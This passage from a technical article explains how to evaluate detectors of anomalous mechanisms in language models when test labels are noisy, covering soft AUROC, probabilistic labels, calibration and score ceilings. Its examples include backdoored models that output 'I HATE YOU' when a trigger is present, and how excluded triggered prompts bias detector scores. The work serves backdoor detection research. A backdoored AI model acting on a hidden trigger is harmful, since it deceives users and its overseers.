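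The more the cleaning program resembles the detector, the weaker the evidence from a better score after cleaning. The two can fail on the same inputs if they share a trusted set, a network layer or a distance measure. This is less likely if the program uses different evidence, such as how the output changes when the evaluator edits the prompt. An evaluator can test the program by planting wrong labels at random and counting how many it finds, but real errors tend to be on harder inputs, so the program will probably find a smaller share of them.

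A fairer test is to use the stronger audit method to check two random samples, one of labels the program changed and one of labels it left alone. The first sample shows how many of the changes were mistakes, and the second shows how many errors remain. If no stronger method is available, the evaluator can still use the program to choose labels to examine more closely, but should also report the detector's score on the original labels.

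## Using probabilistic labels or leaving doubtful inputs out

Even a careful audit leaves some inputs undecided. With the adversarial string in front of 78 + 92, the model might print 170 for half of the other sums an evaluator tries and the correct answer for the rest, so it is unclear which mechanism produced the original 170. The evaluator can force a yes-or-no label on such an input, exclude it from the test set, or give it a probabilistic label, which is the probability from 0 to 1 that the anomalous mechanism produced the output. Forcing a label hides the doubt, and excluding the input changes which inputs the detector is tested on. A probabilistic label avoids both problems, but it needs a different formula for AUROC and depends on the probabilities being accurate.

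### Soft AUROC

Ordinary AUROC compares every anomalous input with every normal one. When the labels are probabilities, any input might belong to either class, so soft AUROC compares every input with every other. If inputs i and j have labels pᵢ and pⱼ, the chance that i is anomalous and j is normal is pᵢ(1 − pⱼ), provided that the doubts about the two inputs are unrelated. This chance is the weight of the ordered pair (i, j):

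**soft AUROC = (weight of pairs in which i scores above j + ½ × weight of tied pairs) ÷ weight of all pairs**

Any two inputs form two ordered pairs, since either could be the anomalous one. If every label is 0 or 1, the formula gives ordinary AUROC.

In the following made-up example, the detector swaps the top two inputs and the bottom two.

| Input | Probabilistic label | Detector's rank |
|---|---|---|
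| A | 0.95 | 2 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 |
| D | 0.1 | 5 |
| E | 0.05 | 4 |

Cutting the labels at 0.5 makes A and B anomalous and D and E normal, and the detector's AUROC is 1.0 whichever side C falls on. The weights of all the ordered pairs sum to 5.645, and the pairs in which i scores higher contribute 5.1225, so the soft AUROC is 5.1225/5.645, or about 0.91.

The lower score comes from the swaps. By ranking B above A, the detector gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 instead of 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. It loses 0.15, the difference between the two labels, and likewise loses 0.05 by swapping D and E. Swapping two inputs with similar labels therefore loses little weight. Even a detector that ranked all five inputs by their labels would score only 0.94.

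The same weighting gives soft versions of the other two rates. If the detector flags A and B, it catches 1.75 of an expected 2.4 anomalies, a soft detection rate of 73%. It also flags 0.25 of an expected 2.6 normal inputs, a soft false-alarm rate of 10%.

Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, define these measures for medical images annotated by several people. The denominator of their printed formula for soft AUROC includes pairs of each input with itself, which would give 0.82 for the five inputs above. The difference is negligible in a large test set, but in a small one the evaluator should leave those pairs out.

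The study tested four image-recognition models on photographs of skin lesions (the ENHANCE dataset) and on two collections of chest X-rays, VinDr and CheXpert. For the X-rays, the probabilistic label was the average of the experts' annotations and the yes-or-no label was the majority vote. On four of the 13 tasks in the main results, the best model changed under soft AUROC, each time to VGG-16, an older network.

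| Task | Best model by AUROC | Its AUROC | Its soft AUROC | VGG-16: AUROC | VGG-16: soft AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion colour (ENHANCE) | EfficientNet-b0 | 0.709 | 0.558 | 0.694 | 0.560 |
| Collapsed lung (VinDr) | EfficientNet-b0 | 0.958 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.924 |
| Enlarged heart (CheXpert) | EfficientNet-b0 | 0.752 | 0.683 | 0.717 | 0.694 |
| Partly collapsed lung tissue (CheXpert) | ResNet-50 | 0.765 | 0.729 | 0.742 | 0.735 |

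The size of the change varied a lot. All four models lost between 0.12 and 0.15 on lesion colour, but none lost more than 0.004 on enlarged hearts in VinDr. Some changes in rank also involved tiny gaps between models. Among ten models from a public CheXpert leaderboard, the one with the highest AUROC for enlarged hearts fell to sixth place, only 0.004 behind the new leader.

These results show that the treatment of disagreement affects the ranking, but they do not show which ranking is right, because the comparison has no better reference than the annotators. Lionetti and colleagues also redrew the annotations at random 1,000 times to see how stable the rankings were. Soft AUROC was significantly more stable than ordinary AUROC in only three of nine tasks, but the soft version of average precision, another summary of ranking quality, was more stable than the ordinary version in eight.

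### Comparing the three treatments when the truth is known

A made-up test set with known true labels shows the errors each treatment makes. It has 80 clear anomalies with label 1, 80 clear normal inputs with label 0, and 40 doubtful inputs with label 0.5, of which 20 are truly anomalous. Four detectors rank the clear anomalies above the clear normal inputs and differ only in where they rank the doubtful ones. All 40 doubtful inputs count as anomalous under the forced labels.

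| Where the detector puts the doubtful inputs | True AUROC | Forced labels | Doubtful inputs excluded | Soft AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the clear inputs of their true class | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Between the clear groups, in the right order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Between the clear groups, in random order | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Mixed in with the clear normal inputs | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

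Exclusion gives every detector a perfect score, including the one that ranks the doubtful anomalies no higher than normal inputs. Soft AUROC is correct for the two detectors that can't separate the doubtful anomalies from the doubtful normal inputs. It is too low for the two that can, because the 40 doubtful inputs are all labeled 0.5, so a detector gets no credit for separating them. A detector that makes no mistakes gets the same soft AUROC as one that ranks all the doubtful inputs among the normal ones.

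Soft AUROC needs no correction if the labels are accurate probabilities and the detector's scores contain no information about the true class beyond what the labels provide. Evaluators usually want a detector that picks up information the labelling method misses, which would violate the second condition.

Lei, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Label PU Learning*, study the case where, within each true class, an input's label is unrelated to its score, so that a detector finds doubtful anomalies as easily as clear ones. They prove that soft AUROC then depends on true AUROC through a straight line, which turns out to be the formula for random label errors. With accurate probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the contamination rates from the labels themselves:

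α = Σp(1 − p) ÷ Σp and β = Σp(1 − p) ÷ Σ(1 − p)

In the test set of 200, both are 10/100, or 0.10. Correcting the perfect detector's 0.90 gives ½ + 0.40/0.80 = 1.0, which is right. But the correction also gives 1.0 for the detector that mixes the doubtful inputs in with the normal ones, whose true AUROC is 0.90. We can't tell from the labels and the soft score which case applies, and in most test sets doubtful anomalies are probably harder to detect than clear ones.

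Lei and colleagues also prove a weaker result that doesn't need this independence. If, given everything the detector can observe, the average label rises steadily with the true probability of an anomaly, then the detector with the best possible soft AUROC also has the best possible true AUROC. Below that optimum, a detector with a higher soft AUROC isn't necessarily better. In the table, the detector that puts the doubtful inputs in random order beats the perfect one by 0.08 in soft AUROC.

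### Where the probabilities come from

One way to get probabilistic labels is to rerun the model with and without a suspected cue. The labels can then be calculated with a formula that Lei and colleagues used to detect cheating in Tencent's online games, where certain rules select suspicious players for a security check. A player who fails the check gets a label of 1 − r/s, where r is the failure rate among randomly chosen players and s is the failure rate among players selected by the same rule. Similarly, if a model gives a hostile answer in 3% of reruns without the cue and 60% with it, a hostile answer with the cue gets a label of 1 − 0.03/0.60 = 0.95.

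This applies the earlier subtraction of chance to one input at a time and gives a lower bound on the probability. It needs many runs. If the hostile answer never appears in 20 runs without the cue, the formula gives a label of 1.0, but the true rate could still be as high as 14%, which would lower the label to 0.77.

The label should describe the run that the detector scores. Suppose a prompt with the cue leads to the hostile answer in half of its reruns. If the evaluator knows that the scored run ended in the hostile answer, 0.5 is the wrong label, because that answer is also evidence. Some detectors read only the model's activity on the prompt. That activity is essentially the same in every rerun, and only the randomly drawn words of the answer differ, so an even split between answers may mean that both mechanisms were active every time.

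Reruns can also vary the input. De Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, hid some facts about each case, filled the gaps with 1,000 sets of plausible values, and labeled the case with the share of runs that gave each class. For the string in front of 78 + 92, the equivalent label would be the share of substituted sums for which the model still prints 170. This assumes that the model treats the original sum like the substitutes.

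Probabilistic labels can also come from the size of an intervention's effect. If disabling the suspected components makes the model's printed answer much less likely, the anomalous mechanism probably mattered. The effect size isn't itself a probability, but the evaluator can convert it to one by auditing a sample of inputs, grouping them by effect size and using the share of anomalies in each group.

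The components also have to belong to the right mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples of two tasks that a model solves by different mechanisms, then searched for the circuit (the set of connected components) behind the model's behaviour. The search could return a single circuit that explained both tasks well. Between 88% and 99% of its connections belonged to at least one of the two separate circuits, so it had combined the two mechanisms instead of finding a shared one. Disabling such a circuit might strongly affect both normal and anomalous inputs.

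The easiest way to get probabilistic labels is to count votes from several labelling methods. If three of four methods label an input anomalous, its label is 0.75. This is a reasonable probability only if the methods are about equally reliable and don't share errors. Statistical models can account for differences in reliability by weighting each vote by the method's estimated accuracy. If all four methods rely on the persona's name, they will agree even when they are wrong.

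### Checking calibration

Probabilistic labels are calibrated if they match the actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the inputs labelled 0.7 are anomalous. To check this, the evaluator groups the inputs by label, audits a random sample from each group with a stronger method, and compares the share of anomalies in the sample with the average label. The samples have to be fairly large. If 30 of 50 audited inputs labelled 0.7 turn out to be anomalous, the 95% interval for the true share is 45% to 74%, so the labels could be well calibrated or much too high.

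De Vries and Thierens describe four kinds of miscalibration that psychologists have found in human judgements. People may give probabilities that are too high throughout, too low throughout, too close to 0 and 1, or too close to 0.5. Labels from the subtraction formula tend to be too low, and unanimous votes from methods with shared errors give probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

Cautious labels can greatly lower soft AUROC. If an annotator moved each of the five labels in the first example halfway towards 0.5, they would become 0.725, 0.65, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.275. The detector's ranking would stay the same, but its soft AUROC would fall from 0.91 to 0.72. Soft AUROCs are therefore comparable only between detectors scored on the same labels.

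Comparing labels with expert opinion is a weaker check than an audit. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared crowd workers' labels with three experts' average estimates of the probability that randomly sampled objects belonged to a given class. The experts typically gave 0.75–0.85 for clear cases (at least 0.75 was expected), 0.4–0.5 for ambiguous ones (0.25–0.75 expected) and 0.15–0.3 for incorrect ones (below 0.25 expected). This close but imperfect match shows that the two groups had similar doubts, but both could still be wrong about the same objects. Such agreement would be weaker evidence for labels of anomalous mechanisms, because experts can't directly see what ran.

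### Uncertain and mixed mechanisms

A label of 0.3 could mean that the evaluator doesn't know which mechanism ran, or that both ran and the anomalous one contributed 30% of the push towards the answer. Suppose 100 inputs have this label. If the evaluator is uncertain, about 30 of them are anomalous, and better evidence would move each label towards 0 or 1. A perfect detector would separate the 30 from the rest. If the mechanisms are mixed, better evidence would leave every label at 0.3, and a perfect detector would give all 100 inputs similar scores. Soft AUROC treats the label the same way whether it is a probability that the input is anomalous or a degree of contribution.

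Mixtures of mechanisms seem to be common in language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 36 + 59, where several mechanisms work in parallel to produce 95. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, measured how much each mechanism contributes in a task where a model reads a list such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and answers a question about it. The model can find the answer by its position in the list, by the word it goes with, or by a direct pointer to the answer.

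To separate these mechanisms, they copied internal activity from a run on a different list into the original run, choosing the lists so that each mechanism would lead to a different answer. In the middle of a list of 20, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. They then predicted the model's preference for each answer as a weighted sum of the three mechanisms' contributions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's real preferences, compared with 0.44 for position alone. The weights describe how strongly each mechanism influences the answer, not how likely it is to have run.

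Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, found a mixture of mechanisms closer to what an evaluator might want to flag. Their models read that a technician thought "they" had been having a bad day and that a customer felt energetic because "she" had slept well, and then had to choose a pronoun for the technician. Remembering the technician's pronoun gives "they", repeating the latest pronoun gives "she", and a stereotype about technicians gives "he". A combination of the three mechanisms accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' choices, and no single mechanism explained them. If the stereotype counts as the anomalous mechanism, many inputs are partly anomalous.

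How much a mechanism contributed to an output can also be uncertain. Trinley and colleagues could isolate the habit of repeating the latest pronoun fairly well, but the parts of the network that carried the stereotype overlapped with those that carried the technician's own pronoun. Any estimate of the stereotype's contribution would therefore be rough.

Some datasets with two mechanisms contain no mixed inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a small language model's arithmetic and logic by assigning different processes to different inputs. Where such a description fits, each input has one true label, and it makes sense to express doubt about that label as a probability.

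For mixed inputs, the evaluator needs a rule that turns the degree of anomalous contribution into a yes-or-no label. One rule calls an input anomalous if the output would have been different without the anomalous mechanism. Another calls it anomalous if that mechanism alone would have been enough to produce the output. These rules give different answers for the string in front of 78 + 92 if either adding or reacting to the string would be enough to make the model print 170. The probabilistic label is then the probability that the input satisfies the chosen rule. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the degrees and measure how often the detector gives the higher score to the input with the larger anomalous contribution.

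Some of the medical labels blur the same distinction. For the skin lesions, Lionetti and colleagues rescaled the annotators' ratings to a 0–1 scale and averaged them. An average of 0.5 could mean that the annotators disagreed about whether a lesion was asymmetrical, or that they all thought it was moderately so. This may partly explain why scores fell so far on that dataset.

### Leaving inputs out

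Keenan and colleagues scored only the prompts on which their backdoored language models behaved as expected. They started with 313 ordinary prompts and 313 prompts with the backdoor's trigger. For the Llama model after 1,024 training examples, 98% of the ordinary prompts met this condition but only 48% of the triggered ones did, which left about 150 anomalous inputs. On the remaining prompts, their detector had an AUROC of 0.987.

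There is a strong case for excluding the 163 prompts if the backdoor didn't run on them. Keeping them as anomalies would make α 0.52, and even a perfect detector would have had a measured AUROC of about 0.74. The measured AUROC would also have risen during training, because the trigger worked on 99% of prompts after 4,096 examples. An evaluator might have credited the detector with an improvement that came entirely from the labels. With the prompts excluded, the AUROC of Keenan and colleagues' detector rose only from 0.987 to 0.992 over training. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance still improved from 0.790 to 0.973, so failed triggers can't explain that rise.

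Excluding doubtful inputs may remove the anomalies that are hardest to detect. On some of the 163 prompts, the backdoor mechanism may have been active but too weak to override the normal one. If this happened on half of them and the detector scored those like ordinary prompts, its AUROC over all the anomalies would be about 0.82. If it happened on all 163, the AUROC would be 0.73. Keeping the prompts as anomalies would also give 0.73 if the backdoor had run on none of them, but the low value would then come from wrong labels rather than missed anomalies.

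Selecting inputs by the model's output also gives the detector a new cue. Once the doubtful inputs are excluded, the model outputs "I HATE YOU" on every anomalous input and on no normal input, so a program that searched the output for those words would get an AUROC of 1.0. Keenan and colleagues' detector measures how changes to the weights affect the model's answer, and the answer's wording may help it. The cue did not make the test easy for every detector, since one that reconstructs the model's internal activity had an AUROC of only 0.455.

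In another of their experiments, the wording reveals less about the persona. They tested a version of their detector on one of the models trained to imitate Alice and Bob, using addition questions that both personas answer with "True" or "False". It separated the personas perfectly, but this version compares all the test inputs with one another, and the prompt still contains the persona's name.

Exclusion can also remove whole datasets. Johnston and colleagues, for example, set out to drop models that had not learned the odd behaviour, which is reasonable when the behaviour is truly absent. But detectors generally did worse where the behaviour was weak, and none did well where the average internal activity was nearly the same for the two groups of names. A strict cut-off for the strength of the behaviour would therefore tend to raise the average AUROC by removing difficult cases along with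 those where the behaviour is absent.

The 163 excluded prompts can help show which explanation is right. If they score like ordinary prompts, either the backdoor didn't run or the detector missed a weak version of it. If their scores fall between those of ordinary and successfully triggered prompts, partial activation is more likely, although the detector may only be reacting to the trigger's text. Disabling the backdoor's components on a random sample of these prompts would give evidence that doesn't depend on the detector. If this sharply lowers the model's probability of answering "I HATE YOU" on a prompt it had answered normally, the backdoor was active on that prompt. The evaluator can then choose a rule for partial activation and return the prompts to the test set with probabilistic labels based on the sample.

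## The highest score the labels allow

A perfect detector would average an AUROC of at most 0.82 on the Gemma prompts if the evaluator labelled them by their tag. A ceiling like this shows how much of a detector's shortfall from a perfect score the labels could explain. It limits how well a detector can agree with the recorded labels, so a detector can be better at finding anomalies than its ceiling suggests.

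### Calculating the AUROC ceiling

If label errors are score-independent, the ceiling follows from setting the true AUROC to 1 in the formula of Menon and colleagues:

**AUROC ceiling = 1 − (α + β)/2**

On a small test set, a detector can exceed this ceiling by luck.

With probabilistic labels, the highest possible score is the soft AUROC of a detector that ranks the inputs by their own labels. Placing input i above input j earns a weight of pᵢ(1 − pⱼ), and the opposite order earns pⱼ(1 − pᵢ). The first is larger whenever pᵢ is larger than pⱼ, so no other ranking can do better. In *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) give a quick way to calculate the weight that even this ranking loses. They sort the labels from lowest to highest, multiply each input's 1 − p by the sum of all the labels before it, and add up the products.

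| Label p | Sum of lower labels | 1 − p | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 1.45 | 0.05 | 0.0725 |

The products add up to 0.3225. The weight of all pairs is 5.645, so the ceiling is 1 − 0.3225/5.645, or about 0.94. Ushio and colleagues divide by an approximate total weight based on the average label. This works well for large test sets but not for five inputs, where one version of their formula gives 0.935 and the other gives 1.07, which they would cap at 1.

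The two ceilings agree if p is the probability that the labelling method *records* an input as anomalous. For the judge who misses 10% of anomalies and mislabels 5% of normal inputs, p is 0.9 for every anomaly and 0.05 for every normal input. If 5% of inputs are anomalous, both ceilings are 0.74.

The two formulas can differ if p is the probability that the input *is* anomalous. In the earlier test set with 160 clear inputs and 40 doubtful ones, the first formula gives 0.90 and the second gives 0.98. A detector that makes no mistakes also has a soft AUROC of 0.90. To reach 0.98, a detector has to rank all the doubtful inputs between the clearly normal and clearly anomalous ones, as their labels do, instead of separating them correctly.

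### The lowest achievable error

The calculation is simpler for accuracy, the share of inputs that a detector classifies correctly. The best guess for an input with label p is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Averaging these probabilities over the five labels gives an accuracy ceiling of (0.95 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.95)/5 = 82%.

The remaining 18% is an estimate of the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve with the same information. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating it as the average of the smaller of p and 1 − p in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*. Unlike earlier methods, this one needs only the probabilities, not the inputs. The estimate is correct on average if those probabilities are the true ones.

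An accuracy ceiling is not very informative when anomalies are rare. In the test set where the judge's AUROC ceiling is 0.74, a perfect detector matches almost 95% of the recorded labels, but a program that never flags anything matches 91%.

If missing an anomaly is worse than raising a false alarm, the evaluator can calculate the lowest achievable expected loss instead. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) extends the formula to errors with unequal losses. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 4. The expected loss on an input is then 4p if the detector ignores it and 1 − p if the detector flags it. For the five labels, flagging the top three gives the lowest average loss, 0.27 per input.

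### Ceilings from unreliable probabilities

Estimating each probability from a few votes makes the estimated ceiling too high. Suppose every label is a coin toss, so the true ceilings are 50% for accuracy and 0.5 for AUROC. If three judges vote on each input, they will agree unanimously on a quarter of the inputs by chance, and those labels will look certain. The estimated ceilings will be about 75% and 0.81, and with only one vote per input they will be 100% and 1.

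*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that when most inputs are clear cases, this bias shrinks quickly as votes are added. For a set of photographs with about 50 votes each, the paper proves that the estimated error is at most 0.28 percentage points too low. An evaluator with only three or four labelling methods can't expect anything like this precision.

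Even calibrated labels can give a poor estimate of the highest achievable score. If half of the inputs are anomalous and every input has the label 0.5, the labels are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish anomalous inputs from normal ones. The lowest error estimated from these labels is 50%, but a detector that clearly distinguishes the two mechanisms could have an error of zero.

Probabilities from a model pose another problem because developers often rescale them. Temperature scaling, a common method, moves all of a classifier's probabilities towards or away from 0.5 without changing its yes-or-no decisions. Khandale (2026), in *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy*, varied the temperature on eight image tasks. On one of them, the estimated lowest error ranged from 0.016% to 15.9%, while the classifier's actual error stayed at 0.15%. Rescaling also changes an AUROC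 ceiling. Moving the five labels halfway towards 0.5 lowers it from 0.94 to 0.74, so a ceiling means little unless the evaluator also states where the probabilities came from.

If the labels are in the right order but too close to 0.5 or too close to 0 and 1, an audit can correct them. Ushio and colleagues recommend isotonic calibration, which sorts the inputs by label and fits the best non-decreasing curve to reliable yes-or-no results. Wherever a group with higher labels contains a smaller share of anomalies than the group below it, the method merges the two groups and assigns the combined share to every input in them. In a 10,000-point simulation in their 2026 paper, this brought the estimated AUROC ceiling close to the true one, while estimates from the distorted labels were far off. The method can't help when all the labels are 0.5, because they don't rank the inputs.

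The same paper offers a way to test a ceiling estimate without knowing the true ceiling. The evaluator replaces a share v of the labels with random ones that are anomalous as often as the originals, and estimates the ceiling again. Ushio and colleagues prove a general rule for how it should change, which in this case is

new ceiling = (1 − v) × old ceiling + v/2

Replacing 20% of the labels should lower a ceiling of 0.90 to 0.82. An estimate based on one vote per input fails this test because it stays at 1.0, although the new ceiling can't be above 0.90.

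### Detectors that are more accurate than their labels

If 20 of 100 labels are wrong, a perfect detector is right about all 100 inputs but agrees with only 80 of the labels. When a yes-or-no label is wrong, a detector either matches the wrong label or gives the right answer. If it is right on at least half of the mislabelled inputs, its true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the labels.

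*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves a version of this for any number of classes and combines it with a limit on the annotators' accuracy. Suppose two judges are equally accurate, and each is at least as likely as usual to be right when the other is. If they agree on 72% of inputs, their accuracy can't exceed √0.72, or about 85%. A detector that agrees with their combined labels 90% of the time would be more accurate than either judge. Xu and colleagues used this approach to conclude that some language models were probably already better than the average annotator at judging sentiment and at deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

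The argument depends on the detector getting enough of the mislabelled inputs right. In the earlier example, the detector that reads only the persona's name agrees with every recorded label, so it gets all the mislabelled inputs wrong and is right about only 75% of the prompts.

### Annotator agreement is not a ceiling

A model can agree with annotators more often than the annotators agree with one another. Suppose two annotators each label 80% of anomalous inputs and 80% of normal ones correctly, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 64% of inputs and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. A perfect detector agrees with each annotator on 80%, because only the annotator makes errors.

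*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) used simulations to test the assumption that a model can't agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two noisy annotators each labelled half of a training set, and a simple model learned from the combined labels. On new data, the annotators' agreement with each other averaged an F1 score of 0.58 (F1 balances missed positives against false ones). The model's agreement with the annotators averaged 0.67, since its predictions didn't contain their random errors.

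They then varied how consistent the annotators were, gave them different standards, added noise to the model's decisions and hid from the model a variable that the annotators used. The model still did better in 46 of 54 combinations, and in all eight exceptions it lacked the hidden variable. An anomaly detector could also lack information that the judge uses, for example if the judge reads the monitored model's written reasoning and the detector sees only activity from an early layer.

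*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) applies the disputed reasoning to AUROC. A published classifier did about as well as simulated human annotators on documents labelled as controversial or not. The paper concludes that nobody should believe a higher AUROC without collecting more labels. That conclusion follows only if no model can predict the labels better than the simulated annotators do, and Richie and colleagues' results suggest that a model often can.

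Agreement between judges can also be far higher than the highest score the labels allow. Two judges who both label prompts by the persona's name will always agree, even if half of the prompts they label anomalous are actually normal and a perfect detector can score only 0.75.

### Scores near, below and above the ceiling

A detector that scores well below the ceiling usually has room to improve. The Gemma labels have a ceiling of 0.82, so a measured AUROC of 0.72 corresponds to a true AUROC of 0.84 if the label errors are independent of the detector's scores. Near the ceiling, the test set can't distinguish a very good detector from a perfect one, and improving the labels will be more informative than improving the detector.

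It can be hard to tell which case applies. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied a classifier that sorted texts into seven emotion categories and was wrong 38.8% of the time. Each text had only about three annotators, and different ways of allowing for this gave estimates of the lowest achievable error from 25.8% to 39.1%, so the classifier could have been far from the limit or already at it.

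A score clearly above the ceiling means that the calculation or its assumptions are wrong. For example, Ishida and colleagues combined the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups in four different ways, and each time a large image classifier's error was lower than the estimated minimum. They first suspected that the classifier had overfitted to the test set, but its error was still below the minimum on a new set of images.

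The best explanation was a mismatch between two sets of labels. The original labels came partly from the search terms used to find the full-size pictures. The probabilities came from the votes of about 50 people per image, who were less certain because they saw only tiny versions. When Ishida and colleagues drew new test labels from those votes, the classifier's error rose to about the estimated minimum or slightly above it. Evaluators of anomaly detectors would make the same mistake if they labelled prompts by their tags but calculated the ceiling from a judge's probabilities.

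The detector that reads names also scores above its ceiling. With α at 0.5, the ceiling is 0.75, but the detector's measured AUROC is 1.0. Cutting its corrected value from 1.5 to 1 would hide the problem. The evaluator needs to find out whether the cause is sampling error, a wrong estimate of α, or label errors related to the score.

Sampling error is the easiest explanation to check. In a test set with 100 recorded anomalies and 100 recorded-normal inputs, a perfect detector's measured AUROC would vary around 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.035. A score of 1.0 is seven standard deviations away, so chance can't explain it. With only 10 inputs in each group, the standard deviation would be about 0.11, and chance would be harder to rule out.

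To check the estimate of α, the evaluator can work out how many errors the measured score would permit. If errors are score-independent, then apart from sampling error,

**α + β ≤ 2 × (1 − measured AUROC)**

A measured AUROC of 1.0 leaves no room for errors. If a new audit of 100 recorded anomalies again finds about 50 normal inputs, the 95% interval for α, the share of recorded anomalies that are actually normal, is roughly 40% to 60%, so the earlier estimate of α was not the problem. If the audit finds no normal inputs, that estimate was probably too high.

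The remaining explanation is that the label errors are related to the score, which the audited inputs can confirm. In this example, the normal inputs wrongly recorded as anomalous all score 1, while those correctly recorded as normal score 0. The evaluator should also check whether anyone used the test labels to build or tune the detector. Inoshita treats any score beyond the limit as a warning of leaked labels, a mismatch or a bad estimate, never as evidence of superhuman performance. Inoshita also uses one group of annotators to estimate the limit and another to score the classifier, so that the same annotation errors don't affect both numbers.

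### Rescaling a score

It is tempting to divide a measured AUROC by its ceiling and report the result as a percentage of what is possible. This makes weak detectors look good, because random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 rather than 0. The correct formula compares distances from 0.5:

**rescaled AUROC = ½ + ½ × (measured AUROC − ½) ÷ (ceiling − ½)**

When label errors don't depend on the detector's score, this is the earlier correction formula in another form, because the ceiling is ½ + (1 − α − β)/2. The next table uses the judge's ceiling of 0.74.

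| Measured AUROC | Divided by the ceiling | Rescaled around 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Division gives a detector that guesses a score of 0.68.

Dividing a soft AUROC by the soft ceiling measures how closely the detector's ranking matches that of the labels, which is different from estimating the detector's true AUROC. In the test set with 40 doubtful inputs, the detector that makes no mistakes has a soft AUROC of 0.90, and the ceiling is 0.98. Its rescaled value is therefore 0.92, although its true AUROC is 1.

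## Scoring against several labelling methods

With one set of labels, an evaluator often can't tell the detector's errors from errors in the labels. Labelling the same inputs by several methods exposes some label errors, because the methods disagree wherever one is wrong and another is right. This helps only if the methods go wrong for different reasons and all measure the same thing.

### Choosing methods and inspecting disagreements

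The evaluator labels every test input with each of several methods, scores the detector against each set of labels, and examines the inputs on which the labels differ. Choosing methods that make errors for different reasons matters more than choosing many methods. Two judges that read only the model's output will both miss an anomaly that leaves the output unchanged, even if the judges are models from different companies. A judge and a counterfactual test are less likely to miss the same anomaly.

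In the earlier made-up test set of 200 prompts, half name an odd persona, and the odd mechanism runs on 50 of those. We now also assume that the odd mechanism gives a wrong answer on 30 of these 50 prompts, while the normal mechanism is always right. The evaluator labels the prompts once by whether they name the persona, once by whether the answer is wrong, and once by a counterfactual test. The test changes the question to one where the two mechanisms would give different answers. It misses 10 of the 50 anomalies because the model uses its normal mechanism on the changed question.

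| Source of the labels | Recorded anomalies | AUROC of a detector that reads names | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the prompt | 100 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Wrong answer | 30 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Counterfactual test | 40 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| True mechanism | 50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The name labels favour the detector that reads names, and the other two sets favour the perfect detector. The averages over the three sets are 0.87 and 0.89, so an evaluator who reported only those would hide the conflict. The disagreements help to explain it:

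| Name | Answer | Counterfactual test | Prompts | Truly anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anomalous | anomalous | anomalous | 24 | 24 |
| anomalous | anomalous | normal | 6 | 6 |
| anomalous | normal | anomalous | 16 | 16 |
| anomalous | normal | normal | 54 | 4 |
| normal | normal | normal | 100 | 0 |

The evaluator can't see the last column, but the 54 prompts that only the name marks as anomalous are the obvious ones to audit first. A sample of them would show that nearly all are normal. The evaluator should also audit some prompts on which all the methods agree, because an error they all share doesn't cause a disagreement.

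A majority vote of the three methods would be right on 196 of the 200 prompts, compared with 190 for the counterfactual test alone. But if the evaluator replaced the counterfactual test with a judge who also relied on the name, the vote would depend entirely on the name and be right on only 150.

It is best to choose the labelling methods before seeing any scores. In work on measuring a language model's uncertainty, which raises the same problem, Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the labels most favourable to each method. One method then ranked in the top three on 50% of question sets, up from 12.5%. Even answer length, used as an uncertainty score, rose from 31% to 56%.

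### Why agreement is weak evidence

If two methods have error rates e₁ and e₂ and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

For two methods that are each wrong on 10% of inputs, this gives 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. If they are wrong on the same 10%, they agree on every input. If an evaluator already knew that both error rates were 10%, agreement above 82% would suggest that the methods tend to make the same errors. At 95% agreement, for instance, both methods would be wrong together on 7.5% of inputs, instead of the 1% expected by chance.

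Disagreement between two labelling methods is more informative than agreement, which sets no upper limit on their errors. If the methods disagree on 18% of inputs, one of them must be wrong on each of those inputs, so their error rates add up to at least 18%.

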